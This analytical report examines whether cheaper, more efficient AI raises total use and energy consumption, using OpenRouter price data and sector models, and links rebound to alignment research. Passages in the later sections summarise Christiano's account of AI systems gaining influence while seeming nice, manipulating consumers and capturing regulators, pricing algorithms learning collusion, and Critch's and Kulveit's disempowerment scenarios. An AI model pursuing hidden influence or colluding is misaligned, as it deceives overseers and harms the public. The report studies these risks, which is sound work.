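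They related the number of tokens each host processed per day to its price, speed, response delay and maximum input length. They also controlled for each model's daily popularity and for lasting differences between its hosts. The estimate therefore measures how the number of tokens a host processes changes when its price moves relative to its competitors' prices. The estimated price elasticity is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

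An elasticity just above 1 would be enough for backfire in the simple theory. Demirer and colleagues nevertheless interpret the estimate as evidence against backfire in the short run, because a host that cuts its price takes much of its extra business from other hosts. Suppose two hosts each process 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and gains 11 million tokens, of which 9 million come from the other host and 2 million are new. If both hosts cut their prices by 10%, the switching cancels out and total use rises from 200 million to 204 million, or 2%. The elasticity is therefore about 1.1 for each host but only 0.2 for the market.

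The numbers in this example are invented. Demirer and colleagues don't estimate the market-wide elasticity; they show only that it is below 1.11. Part of the measured response to price may also come from OpenRouter's routing software, which factors in price when developers let it choose a host.

The estimate covers only open models, because prices for closed ones hardly ever change. It also relies on day-to-day price differences, so it can't measure how many firms will adopt AI over several years because it has become cheap. Demirer and colleagues don't rule out backfire over that longer period. asator's *KI ist anders* quotes a later version of their article to explain why adoption takes time. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis, for example, must redesign its clinical workflows, get regulatory clearance, retrain staff and settle liability questions.

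The 2025 paper calls its elasticities preliminary. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, doesn't mention the elasticities.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Much larger price cuts followed in the summer of 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI released three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. From 27 July to 14 August, developers could use Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, with no end date (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). With both cuts, Terra on OpenRouter was 60% cheaper than at launch and Luna was 90% cheaper, with a million input tokens on Luna costing $0.10 instead of $1.

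OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, a post from August 2026, compares average daily use during the promotion with average daily use from 8 to 26 July. OpenRouter takes a percentage of what developers spend, so it profits when discounts raise spending. The post gives changes in tokens but not in spending, so the spending changes in the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying tokens by price.

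| Model | Price with both cuts, relative to launch | Tokens per day, relative to before | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

The spending figures are rough because the half-price offer was the only discount on the first three of the 19 days. If developers had used Luna equally every day, spending on it would have risen to about 2.25 times its earlier level. The true figure is probably lower, since use presumably grew after the second cut. The baseline is also a problem because it starts just before the models' launch and includes days when few developers had tried them.

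OpenRouter uses Sol, which initially stayed at full price, as a control. Sol launched on the same day as the two discounted models and its use rose by only 11%, so novelty is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold increase. Sol is an imperfect control because some of its users may have switched to the discounted models, which would have held its growth down. Sol's use jumped immediately when it got its own 50% discount on 17 August, which is better evidence that price mattered.

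The surge in use of Terra and Luna does not show that the whole market surged. Their combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, but about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' share. For example, Willison (2026), a software developer, moved a demonstration website from one of Google's cheap models to Luna on the day of the list-price cut. This shifted tokens from Google to Luna, but the website had no new visitors.

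According to the post, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that the marketplace's total volume grew by less than about 15%. Most other companies also processed more tokens, but the discounts may still have drawn usage away from them. Suppose total volume grew by 10%. The discounts created all of that growth if volume would otherwise have stayed flat, but they only moved usage from one model to another if it would have grown by 10% anyway. OpenRouter has no comparison that shows which of these happened.

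In the six days after the promotion on Terra and Luna ended, developers paid twice as much per token but used 38% more tokens per day than during the promotion. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models at a discount, 32% kept using them. OpenRouter attributed the higher volume mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. A few big users can easily distort a before-and-after comparison, which in this case would suggest that doubling the price increases demand. The discounts may also have had a lasting effect by persuading some of these customers to try the models.

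The promotion also differs from an efficiency gain, because Luna's computing per token is very unlikely to have halved on 27 July and doubled again on 15 August. If computing per token fell by 80%, in line with the new list price, 13.8 times as many tokens would take 2.8 times as much computing. If it fell by only 20%, they would take 11 times as much. Both figures omit the computing saved on other models when work moved to Luna, so neither is the net effect. A developer who switches from a much larger model could reduce total computing even while using more tokens.

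### Weaker responses in other data

In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use and found almost no relationship between a model's price and its popularity. A model that costs 10% less gets only about 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz produced the study.

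This comparison is between different models, and cheaper ones tend to be less capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet developers used it slightly more. They used Claude about 9,000 times as much as an old, small model from the Chinese developer Qwen that cost a few cents per million tokens. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one of these models became cheaper but otherwise stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues' data have a milder version of this problem. When they didn't distinguish between models, their estimated elasticity fell from 1.11 to 0.55.

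Aubakirova and colleagues still see "some evidence" of a Jevons paradox, because developers built the cheapest capable models into many more products and total consumption rose sharply. They don't test whether low prices caused the increase.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) grouped models by company and by tier, such as a company's flagships, and followed 20 of these groups for 27 weeks. To try to isolate price changes that didn't result from demand, Lisk predicted prices from the number and quality of competing products. The average elasticity is 0.78.

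For that estimate, Lisk assumed that the full market was twice the size of the use observed on OpenRouter. If it was only 1.5 times the size, the elasticity is 1.10, on the other side of the threshold. A group's average price also falls when developers move to a cheaper model within the group, even if no company changes a price. These elasticities, like those for hosts, include customers who switch between products, so the elasticity for all AI use should be smaller.

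### Cheaper models and better models

Price changes for individual models can't explain most of the growth in AI use. In Lisk's data, weekly use tripled from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion tokens between August 2025 and February 2026, while most models stayed at their launch price. Changes in a given model's price account for only about 0.02% of all price variation. The main causes of the growth include new models, new applications and the growth of OpenRouter itself.

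New models matter partly because they offer the same ability at a lower price. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. When prices fall that far, small differences in elasticity have large effects on use and spending. A market-wide elasticity of 0.9 would raise use about 500-fold and halve spending, while an elasticity of 1.1 would raise use about 2,000-fold and double spending. The confidence interval around the estimate of 1.11 includes both values, even before allowing for switching between hosts.

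As the price of older AI capabilities fell to a thousandth of its former level, developers used much of the savings to move to better models. The average price they paid stayed fairly stable during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, while the median capability of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index that combines several tests.

Individual model releases give some idea of how capability and price separately affect use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of its predecessor fell, so the better model, at a similar price, mostly replaced the old one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. It took little use from competing models, and total use grew along with it. The comparison suggests that cheap models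 expand the market more than better ones do, but it covers only about 20 days on either side of each release. That is enough time for developers to switch models but hardly enough to build the products that a better model makes possible.

A proper rebound estimate would compare actual use with use in a world where models had improved just as much but had not become cheaper to run. Nobody has observed that world, and it may not be coherent, since efficiency gains helped make the better models affordable. Attributing all growth in token use to falling prices would exaggerate rebound, but a flat average price does not show that falling prices had no effect, because some people could afford a capable model only once it had become cheaper.

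### From tokens to electricity

The elasticities above concern tokens and spending, but energy rebound concerns electricity. The elasticity threshold for higher spending matches the one for higher electricity use only if price and electricity per token fall in the same proportion. If a host cuts its price by accepting a lower profit, or because chips have become cheaper, each token takes as much electricity as before, so any extra use raises electricity consumption, even if the elasticity is only 0.2. This increase isn't rebound, because efficiency didn't improve, but token data alone can't distinguish it from rebound.

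OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes several efficiency gains. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs models on chips, which helped cut the cost of serving them by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a small "draft" model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check, and this made token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI attributes further savings to distributing requests better among its machines. These savings don't obviously account for all of the 80% cut in Luna's list price, so OpenAI may also have accepted lower profits.

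OpenAI also describes demand for models growing faster than the capacity to run them. An efficiency gain then saves no electricity in the short run. Suppose a company's chips are always busy and customers are waiting. If each token needs 20% less computing, the same chips process 25% more tokens and draw about as much power as before. Rebound is 100%, whatever the elasticity, until the company changes how many chips it installs. Over a longer period, the company could build fewer data centres because it needs less capacity, or more because each has become more profitable.

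Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency now expects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. In its 2025 report, the agency projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, up from 415 in 2024.

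Electricity use has grown despite efficiency gains, but these totals don't measure rebound, because nobody knows how much electricity data centres would have used without the gains. The projection also depends on supply. The agency lists delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment among the limits on growth.

### AI in offices, factories and freight

AI also affects energy use outside data centres. A factory that uses AI to control its furnaces may need less gas per ton of steel, then sell more steel because it can charge less. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the net effect for the United States and concludes that AI could reduce energy use in commercial buildings but increase it by much more in industry and transport.

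They first estimated how much energy use AI might affect. An earlier study had scored occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could speed up. They assigned each occupation to commercial buildings, industry or commercial transport, averaged the scores within each sector and multiplied each average by the sector's energy use. By this measure, 12.1 of the 35.9 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) that the three sectors use in a year are "exposed" to AI. One quad is about 293 terawatt-hours.

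The change in energy use is then

ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new

Here E is the exposed energy and α is how far AI adoption has gone, from 0 to 1. AI reduces the energy needed per unit of activity by a fraction η, and activity grows by a fraction ε. E_new is energy for entirely new activities, which He and colleagues leave out of their main estimate. If E_new is zero, energy use stays the same when (1 − η)(1 + ε) = 1, so the breakeven point is

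ε = η/(1 − η)

If η is 20%, activity has to grow by 25% to cancel the saving, as in the earlier example of the efficient car.

He and colleagues took ranges for η and ε from other research rather than measuring them, then drew 10,000 random combinations of values, assuming full adoption. The table gives the median net change and the range that contains 90% of the results. The values of η and ε come from the medians of the assumed ranges, and the last column converts them into rebound as defined at the start of the report.

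| Sector | Exposed energy (quads) | η | ε | Breakeven ε | Net change (quads) | Implied rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 4.2 | 15% | 12% | 18% | −0.22 (−0.50 to +0.08) | 65% |
| Industry | 4.5 | 17% | 55% | 21% | +1.25 (+0.49 to +2.19) | about 260% |
| Commercial transport | 3.4 | 21% | 67% | 27% | +1.12 (+0.40 to +2.02) | about 250% |

The total increase is 2.16 quads, or about 630 terawatt-hours, while American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. The projected increase includes petroleum, gas and other fuels as well as electricity, so it doesn't mean that the power grid would need to supply 630 terawatt-hours more. It also assumes full adoption. At a quarter of that, the increase would be 0.54 quads.

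The implied rebounds for industry and transport are far above the 58% average from general equilibrium models. Two assumptions produce them. One is that rebound percentages from the literature can be used directly as increases in activity, though the two quantities are different. If η is 17% and rebound is 55%, activity grows by about 12%, not 55%. He and colleagues acknowledge the difference and report that a strict conversion halves the total, to 1.08 quads, without changing the sign for any sector.

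The other assumption is a multiplier for how strongly each sector's customers respond to lower costs. He and colleagues set it between 1.5 and 2.5 for industry and transport, but between 0.3 and 0.7 for commercial buildings, because demand for heating and office space is largely saturated. With the other parameters at their medians, energy use rises in any sector whose multiplier exceeds about 0.8. The range for commercial buildings is entirely below that figure and the ranges for the other two sectors are well above it, so the choice of ranges largely determines whether each sector's projected energy use rises or falls.

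For this reason, the agreement among the random draws is weaker evidence than it looks. Energy use falls in commercial buildings in 88% of the draws and rises in industry and transport in more than 99%. He and his colleagues say that these percentages are not probabilities, and that estimates of AI-specific rebound don't yet exist for these sectors.

The evidence borrowed for the transport sector fits it poorly. It includes a long-run rebound of about 32% for road transport and a projection that self-driving private cars could increase the distance people travel by up to 60%. The highest figures come from research on Uber and Lyft, which found that these ride-hailing services increased vehicle mileage by 50–150%. But He and colleagues' transport sector covers the energy used by lorries, trains, ships, aircraft and other commercial vehicles, and excludes private cars. Ride-hailing adds mileage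 partly because passengers switch from buses and drivers travel empty between fares, neither of which happens when a railway uses AI to schedule its freight.

Evidence of efficiency gains is firmer for some uses. UPS cut its fuel use by 8–10% with route-planning software, although, as with navigation apps, a saving for one fleet doesn't necessarily reduce fuel use across all traffic. Time savings in office work are harder to convert into energy savings. A lawyer who finishes a contract in half the time doesn't halve the building's heating bill, because the heating stays on for everyone else. For this reason, He and colleagues assume that AI that assists workers saves only 3–15% of energy, well below the time savings in many experiments.

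As a check, they compare their result with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates of AI's effect on productivity, which reach 2.5% over a decade in an optimistic case, and consider the two consistent. But their assumptions imply that activity grows by about 13% across all of industry and 22% across commercial transport, once the parts that AI doesn't affect are included. A productivity gain of a few percent seems unlikely to produce growth on that scale.

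The study is more useful as a guide to what researchers should measure. Whether AI raises or lowers a sector's energy use depends mainly on how much more the sector's customers buy when costs fall. He and colleagues ask statistical agencies to add questions about AI to their energy surveys. AI use is still small in the sectors where the model predicts higher energy use. By the study's measure, AI affects less than 1% of work in industry and transport, so surveys that start soon could record energy use before AI is widely adopted.

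### How little research covers system-wide effects

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that debates about AI and the environment concentrate on direct effects, such as the electricity and water that data centres use. They object to the assumption that more efficient technology will reduce environmental harm by itself, because the outcome also depends on business incentives, policy and social norms. They want researchers to measure rebound in AI by combining life-cycle assessments of products with social and economic analysis, but they do not estimate its size themselves.

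*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, a systematic review by Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), confirms that such measurements are rare. Of the 1,291 studies it covers, 523 deal with the environment. Only 11% of these, or fewer than 60, address systemic effects such as rebound, while 58% look at particular applications. Most of the environmental research is quantitative, but Luna Carmeno and colleagues attribute this largely to studies of computing and applications, which implies that work on systemic effects is more often conceptual. Their main searches ended in December 2024, before any of the OpenRouter studies appeared.

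Among studies of AI applications, 92% expect AI to be good for the environment, compared with 53% of studies that consider systemic effects. Part of the gap probably reflects which questions researchers choose, since many application studies test tools designed to save energy. These tests also miss market-wide responses, as household studies do.

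## From rebound to narrow objectives: what the inference needs

Rebound research suggests a general argument for why tests of one AI tool at a time can miss the combined effects of many systems that each pursue a narrow objective:

1. A system lowers the cost of something while pursuing its own objective.
2. People, firms or other systems respond to the lower cost.
3. Their responses add up to a change that is in nobody's objective.
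4. Checking each system alone therefore misses the change.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives an example that fits these steps. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose a town has 200 tables and 150 groups want to eat out on Saturday. If each group books one table, everyone eats. If each group's assistant books five, the first 40 groups take every table. The other 110 stay at home, and 160 tables are empty because the cancellations come too late. Each assistant has done what its user asked, and a developer who tested one assistant alone would have seen no problem.

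### Testing the premises

AI often saves people money or effort, such as the effort of phoning five restaurants. The premise that an improvement produces savings fails when the improvement costs more than it saves, as Besen and Johnson argued about appliances.

Strong evidence shows that people do more of an activity when it takes less money or time, but the increase offsets anywhere from about 6% of the expected saving for laundry in Kansas to roughly all of it for American highways.

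It is less certain that the responses add up, because some cancel out. In Lemoine's model, for instance, power stations shrink when other industries need less energy. Oil prices show how tiny responses can accumulate. Suppose efficient cars cut the demand for oil by 1% at the current price. The oil price then falls by about 1/(d + s) percent, where d and s are the price elasticities of demand and supply. Buyers everywhere respond by using more oil, which cancels a share d/(d + s) of the saving. With d at 0.4 and s at 1, that share is 29%, within the 20–30% that Gillingham and colleagues consider likely for oil. The share is always below 100%, so this price effect can't cause backfire by itself.

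The claim that the total is "in nobody's objective" also needs a qualification. Drivers don't think about world oil consumption, but they pay for petrol, and its price reflects what it costs to produce, so each driver takes some account of the total. Without a carbon tax, however, the price leaves out the harm from carbon dioxide.

The last step is too strong if it means that nobody could foresee the change. Davis measured direct rebound in a field trial, and an economist who knows d and s can estimate the oil price effect in advance. But inspecting the machine can't predict the change without information about the people who respond to it.

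Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. Their experiment directly supports the last step. They trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each version followed its own rule, so it would have passed a test against that rule. This is a failure of coordination rather than a rebound effect, since nothing became cheaper.

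### The welfare objection

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that a test has missed a change, not that the change is bad. Rebound is largely people getting more of what they want. Borenstein (2015), in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound and Some Implications*, says it occurs because efficiency makes some goods cheaper to use and the savings can make people wealthier. Gillingham and colleagues count rebound as a benefit unless it has severe external costs. They think policymakers who try to "mitigate" it are probably making people worse off by confusing lower energy use with the broader aim of a more efficient economy.

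The most serious objection to using rebound as a warning about AI is that the extra use can benefit the people responsible for it. A family that heats two more rooms after buying a better boiler gets a warmer home. If cheap AI leads people to commission more translations or ask more medical questions, they presumably value the extra use too.

Some of the costs of extra use fall on other people. Gillingham and colleagues give the example of an efficient air conditioner that runs on particularly dirty electricity, where the harm from pollution could exceed the benefit of the extra cooling. Suppose a household runs its air conditioner for 1,000 hours a year at 20 cents an hour. A new model, which costs nothing extra, uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per hour instead of 1, so an hour now costs 10 cents. The household then runs it for 1,200 hours a year.

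The extra 200 hours are worth between 10 and 20 cents each to the household, which pays 10 cents for each. If demand is linear, the household gains $10 from those hours. They also use 100 kilowatt-hours, so they do more harm than good if the pollution from each kilowatt-hour costs other people more than 10 cents. A coal-fired power station emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which puts the break-even point at about $100 per ton of carbon dioxide.

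But even above that threshold, the new air conditioner still reduces pollution, because the household's electricity use falls from 1,000 to 600 kilowatt-hours. With 20% rebound, the benefit to other people is just smaller than an engineer would predict.

Backfire doesn't show net harm either. If the household ran the new model for 2,500 hours, electricity use would rise to 1,250 kilowatt-hours and rebound would be 150%. The household would gain $175: $100 from running the original hours more cheaply and $75 from the extra hours. The additional 250 kilowatt-hours would outweigh that gain only if each did more than 70 cents of damage.

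The inference to AI therefore also needs the premise that the change harms someone and that the people causing it don't pay for the harm. A carbon tax equal to the damage would make the household pay, and then the welfare objection would succeed. A deposit could do the same for restaurant tables.

People's choices are also weaker evidence of benefit when those choices make other people worse off. In the navigation example, every commuter chose the fastest route available and arrived ten minutes later than before. Borenstein's framework also covers consumers who don't optimize perfectly. If people misjudge what they are buying, buying more of it doesn't prove that they are better off.

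Gillingham and colleagues consider the net welfare effect of economy-wide rebound ambiguous, because greater pollution could offset the gains from more efficient production and market adjustments. Measuring energy use alone can't resolve this, since the harm may take another form. For example, a switch from coal to natural gas can replace some carbon dioxide emissions with methane.

### Goodhart's law, collusion and power-seeking

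Rebound is easy to confuse with a badly specified objective. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes, among other examples, a police force that can reduce reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expects machine learning to make such problems worse, because trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods and badly for others.

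A carmaker would be exploiting a measure if its software recognized the official fuel test and saved fuel only during the test. In the rebound case, the car really does burn 20% less petrol per kilometre, so the engineers meet their objective exactly. But their success makes driving cheaper, so people drive more and total petrol use falls by less than 20%.

The distinction depends partly on whose objective is meant. For a government that wants to reduce total fuel use, litres per kilometre is a proxy, and rebound is one reason the proxy is imperfect. But cheating and rebound need different remedies, since a better fuel test would catch the cheating carmaker but have no effect on rebound.

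Collusion is almost the reverse of rebound, which starts with a lower cost and needs no cooperation. Collusion raises prices and so discourages use, which means that breaking up a cartel of petrol stations would cause people to drive more. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and note that pricing algorithms can learn it without anyone intending them to. Many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017, and investigations found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

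The second half of Christiano's essay is about power-seeking. Developers search through huge numbers of possible AI behaviours and keep those that perform well in training. A system that aimed to gain influence would also perform well, because good results lead people to rely on it. Testing whether systems "seem nice" could then favour those best at seeming nice. Rebound does not depend on a hidden aim of this kind. It would occur even if every system in the market had exactly the goals its developer intended, so knowing those goals perfectly would not reveal it.

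### What carries over to AI

The methods of rebound research apply to AI better than its estimates do. An elasticity can describe demand for translations as well as demand for driving, but Gillingham and colleagues warn that each estimate is specific to its time and place. The response to petrol prices varies noticeably even between counties in California, so estimates of it are a poor guide to the market for AI.

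Cost shares matter for AI as much as for washing machines. Suppose drafting documents makes up 20% of the cost of a lawsuit and AI makes drafting 90% cheaper. The lawsuit becomes only 18% cheaper. With a price elasticity of 0.5, people bring about 10% more lawsuits. If drafting were the whole cost, they would bring more than three times as many. Either increase could make other people wait longer for a court date, a delay that the price of a lawsuit doesn't include.

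The time horizon also matters for AI, since a three-week discount on a model can't show how many businesses will eventually depend on cheap AI.

Speed is one way AI could differ. Drivers take years to move house or buy another car, which gives governments time to notice and react. By contrast, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period the day before. Hammond and colleagues use this "flash crash" to show how quickly automated systems can react to one another, although later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash rather than causing it. Physical limits will slow some responses to AI, such as building new power stations.

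Large numbers of identical AI agents may also respond less smoothly than people do. Suppose 1,000 buyers have maximum prices spread evenly between $1 and $2. A price cut from $1.51 to $1.49 attracts 20 more of them. If all 1,000 delegate the decision to copies of one AI model that sets the limit at $1.50, the same cut attracts all 1,000. Nobody could have predicted this jump from an elasticity estimated on price changes that did not cross $1.50. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a related danger, in which one unusual input makes similar agents fail together and their shared mistake looks like agreement to the people monitoring them.

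AI agents may also respond to changes that most people ignore. Many savers leave money in accounts that pay little interest, and banks depend on this. Hammond and colleagues warn of "hyper-switching", in which assistants constantly search for better deals for their users. If assistants moved everyone's savings at once, banks could become unstable.

Some evidence on how AI agents treat shared resources comes from GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe. It put 15 language models in charge of a shared fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. The most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Current models may do better, but studies of human drivers and households can't show whether they do.

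Agents also weaken the welfare objection. A person's choice to drive further is evidence that the trip is worth it to them, but an agent's purchase is evidence of benefit to its user only if the agent represents that user well.

Rebound is hardest to estimate for a service that nobody has sold before, because economists estimate elasticities from past purchases and such a service has none. The main estimate by He and colleagues leaves these services out. A steam engine estimate that left out new services would have missed much of what happened.

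### Arguments about whole systems in alignment research

Several alignment researchers argue that AI could do great harm through society as a whole even if no single system stands out as the cause. None of the main arguments for this view relies on rebound data.

Christiano's version relies on proxies. Companies pursue profit because it roughly tracks value to consumers, but with powerful enough optimization they eventually do better by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. People correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. Christiano suggests there may never be a moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong. This process is gradual and distributed, like rebound, but the underlying problem is Goodhart's law.

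Andrew Critch's argument is closer to rebound. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. In one story, companies automate their management because competitors that do so are faster. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another and form a "production web" that needs no human workers. Goods are cheap and plentiful at first, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. The ending is the same in another version, where engineers lose their jobs before managers do.

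Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, suggests explaining such outcomes by the structure of the market, including monopolies, unions and regulation, rather than by what particular firms do. Jevons explains the iron trade in this way. If one ironmaster had declined to build more furnaces when coal costs fell, another could have built them. Critch therefore wants researchers to reduce competitive pressure as well as give each AI system better goals.

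The weak point of the story is the step from high production to human extinction. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would have no reason to let them starve and could spend some of its wealth on food. Critch's conclusion holds only if competition is so intense that owners give up supervision to keep pace, or that companies that spend anything on people lose out to those that don't. Rebound data support a much weaker claim, that competition and lower costs can expand an activity without anyone planning it.

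*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and consumers. If AI replaces human labour, this need weakens. Companies and governments that keep humans involved fall behind, and economic power then shapes politics and culture in ways that speed up the change. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent the loss of human influence.

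Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, even though machines became far cheaper and better. This fact connects directly to rebound theory through the elasticity of substitution, σ. A constant share corresponds to a σ of 1. If σ between AI and human labour is above 1, labour's share falls as AI gets cheaper, and if it is below 1, labour's share rises. Kulveit and colleagues in effect predict that AI will push σ well above 1, because it could replace human thinking in almost every task instead of a few narrow ones. Economists could test this with the methods they use to study how firms substitute energy for other inputs, though long-run values would be just as hard to estimate.

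The prediction also requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Rebound studies do not need this assumption because they start from an efficiency gain and examine only how people respond to it.

Hammond and colleagues rely more on experiments and past events than the other writers do. None of their 13 case studies concerns rebound, but they call for research on how well simulations of many AI agents match the real world. Rebound research could provide such a check. A simulation should at least reproduce drivers' measured response to a new road before anyone trusts it to predict how a city will respond to a million AI assistants.

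## How impact measures are defined

Between 2015 and 2020, alignment researchers proposed several impact measures, which penalize an AI system for changing the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of these proposals. In slightly simplified notation, it is

total reward = r(s) − λ × d(s, b)

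Here s is the actual state of the world, r is the task reward, and b is the baseline state that the measure compares with s. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s and b into a number. The weight λ (β or μ in some papers) sets how much that number counts relative to the task reward.

Suppose the box-carrying robot earns 50 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route takes 10 steps and breaks the vase, while the route around it takes 14. Without a penalty, the robot scores 4 points more by taking the direct route. Let b be the room with the vase intact, let d be 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it isn't, and apply the penalty once. The robot then goes around the vase whenever λ is above 4.

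A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out too much, though it would be simpler than a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. If the omelette is worth 50 points and the broken eggs count as a deviation of 1, the robot will still cook when λ is below 50. Any λ between 4 and 50 therefore protects the vase and allows the omelette. However, a penalized robot will still do any damage that gains it more points than the penalty takes away.

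### Choosing the baseline

Researchers have mainly considered three baselines. The first, the starting state, is the world as it was when the agent began. The second, inaction from the start, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The third, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The table shows what each baseline encourages a robot to do in three situations.

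| Baseline | Food that someone is about to eat | Vase the robot has just rescued | Door the robot has opened on a windy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the food away | Keeps the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the food alone | Puts the vase back in danger | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the food alone | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

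In one example, a dish of sushi moves along a restaurant's conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. When the customer eats it, the world moves irreversibly away from its starting state, even though the robot did not cause the change. A robot with the starting-state baseline can therefore reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Under either inaction baseline, the customer also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to remove it.

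Using inaction from the start as the baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work to return the world to that baseline. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it over the edge. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline, with a penalty of, say, 2 points per step. The robot loses 30 points if it keeps the vase safe for 15 steps, but if it puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps the 50 points and avoids most of the penalty. The wiki article *low impact* gives a more serious example, in which an AI cures cancer and then takes other actions to keep the world's annual death statistics unchanged.

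*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward. From the next step on, the comparison world also contains a rescued vase, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

But a baseline that is reset to the agent's current situation at every step can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. Once the vase is falling, doing nothing would not save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase. Turner and colleagues address this with an "inaction rollout". The agent uses a model of the world to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing, and compares the result with a simulation of doing nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the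 robot is penalized for dropping it.

Rollouts don't fully solve the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping on a windy day. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts the breakage, so the robot is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, and the robot has no reason to go back and prevent it. If the deviation measure penalizes every change, the robot would even receive a second penalty for closing the door, because that would change the default by saving the vase. The same would apply to a rebound that builds up over years, because the later growth in demand would be part of the default.

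Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable because opening the door was only a means of completing the task, whereas rescuing the vase was the task's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 returning to the baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start, and relying on the task reward to protect the result. If a robot earns points at every step that the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it, it has no reason to put the vase back.

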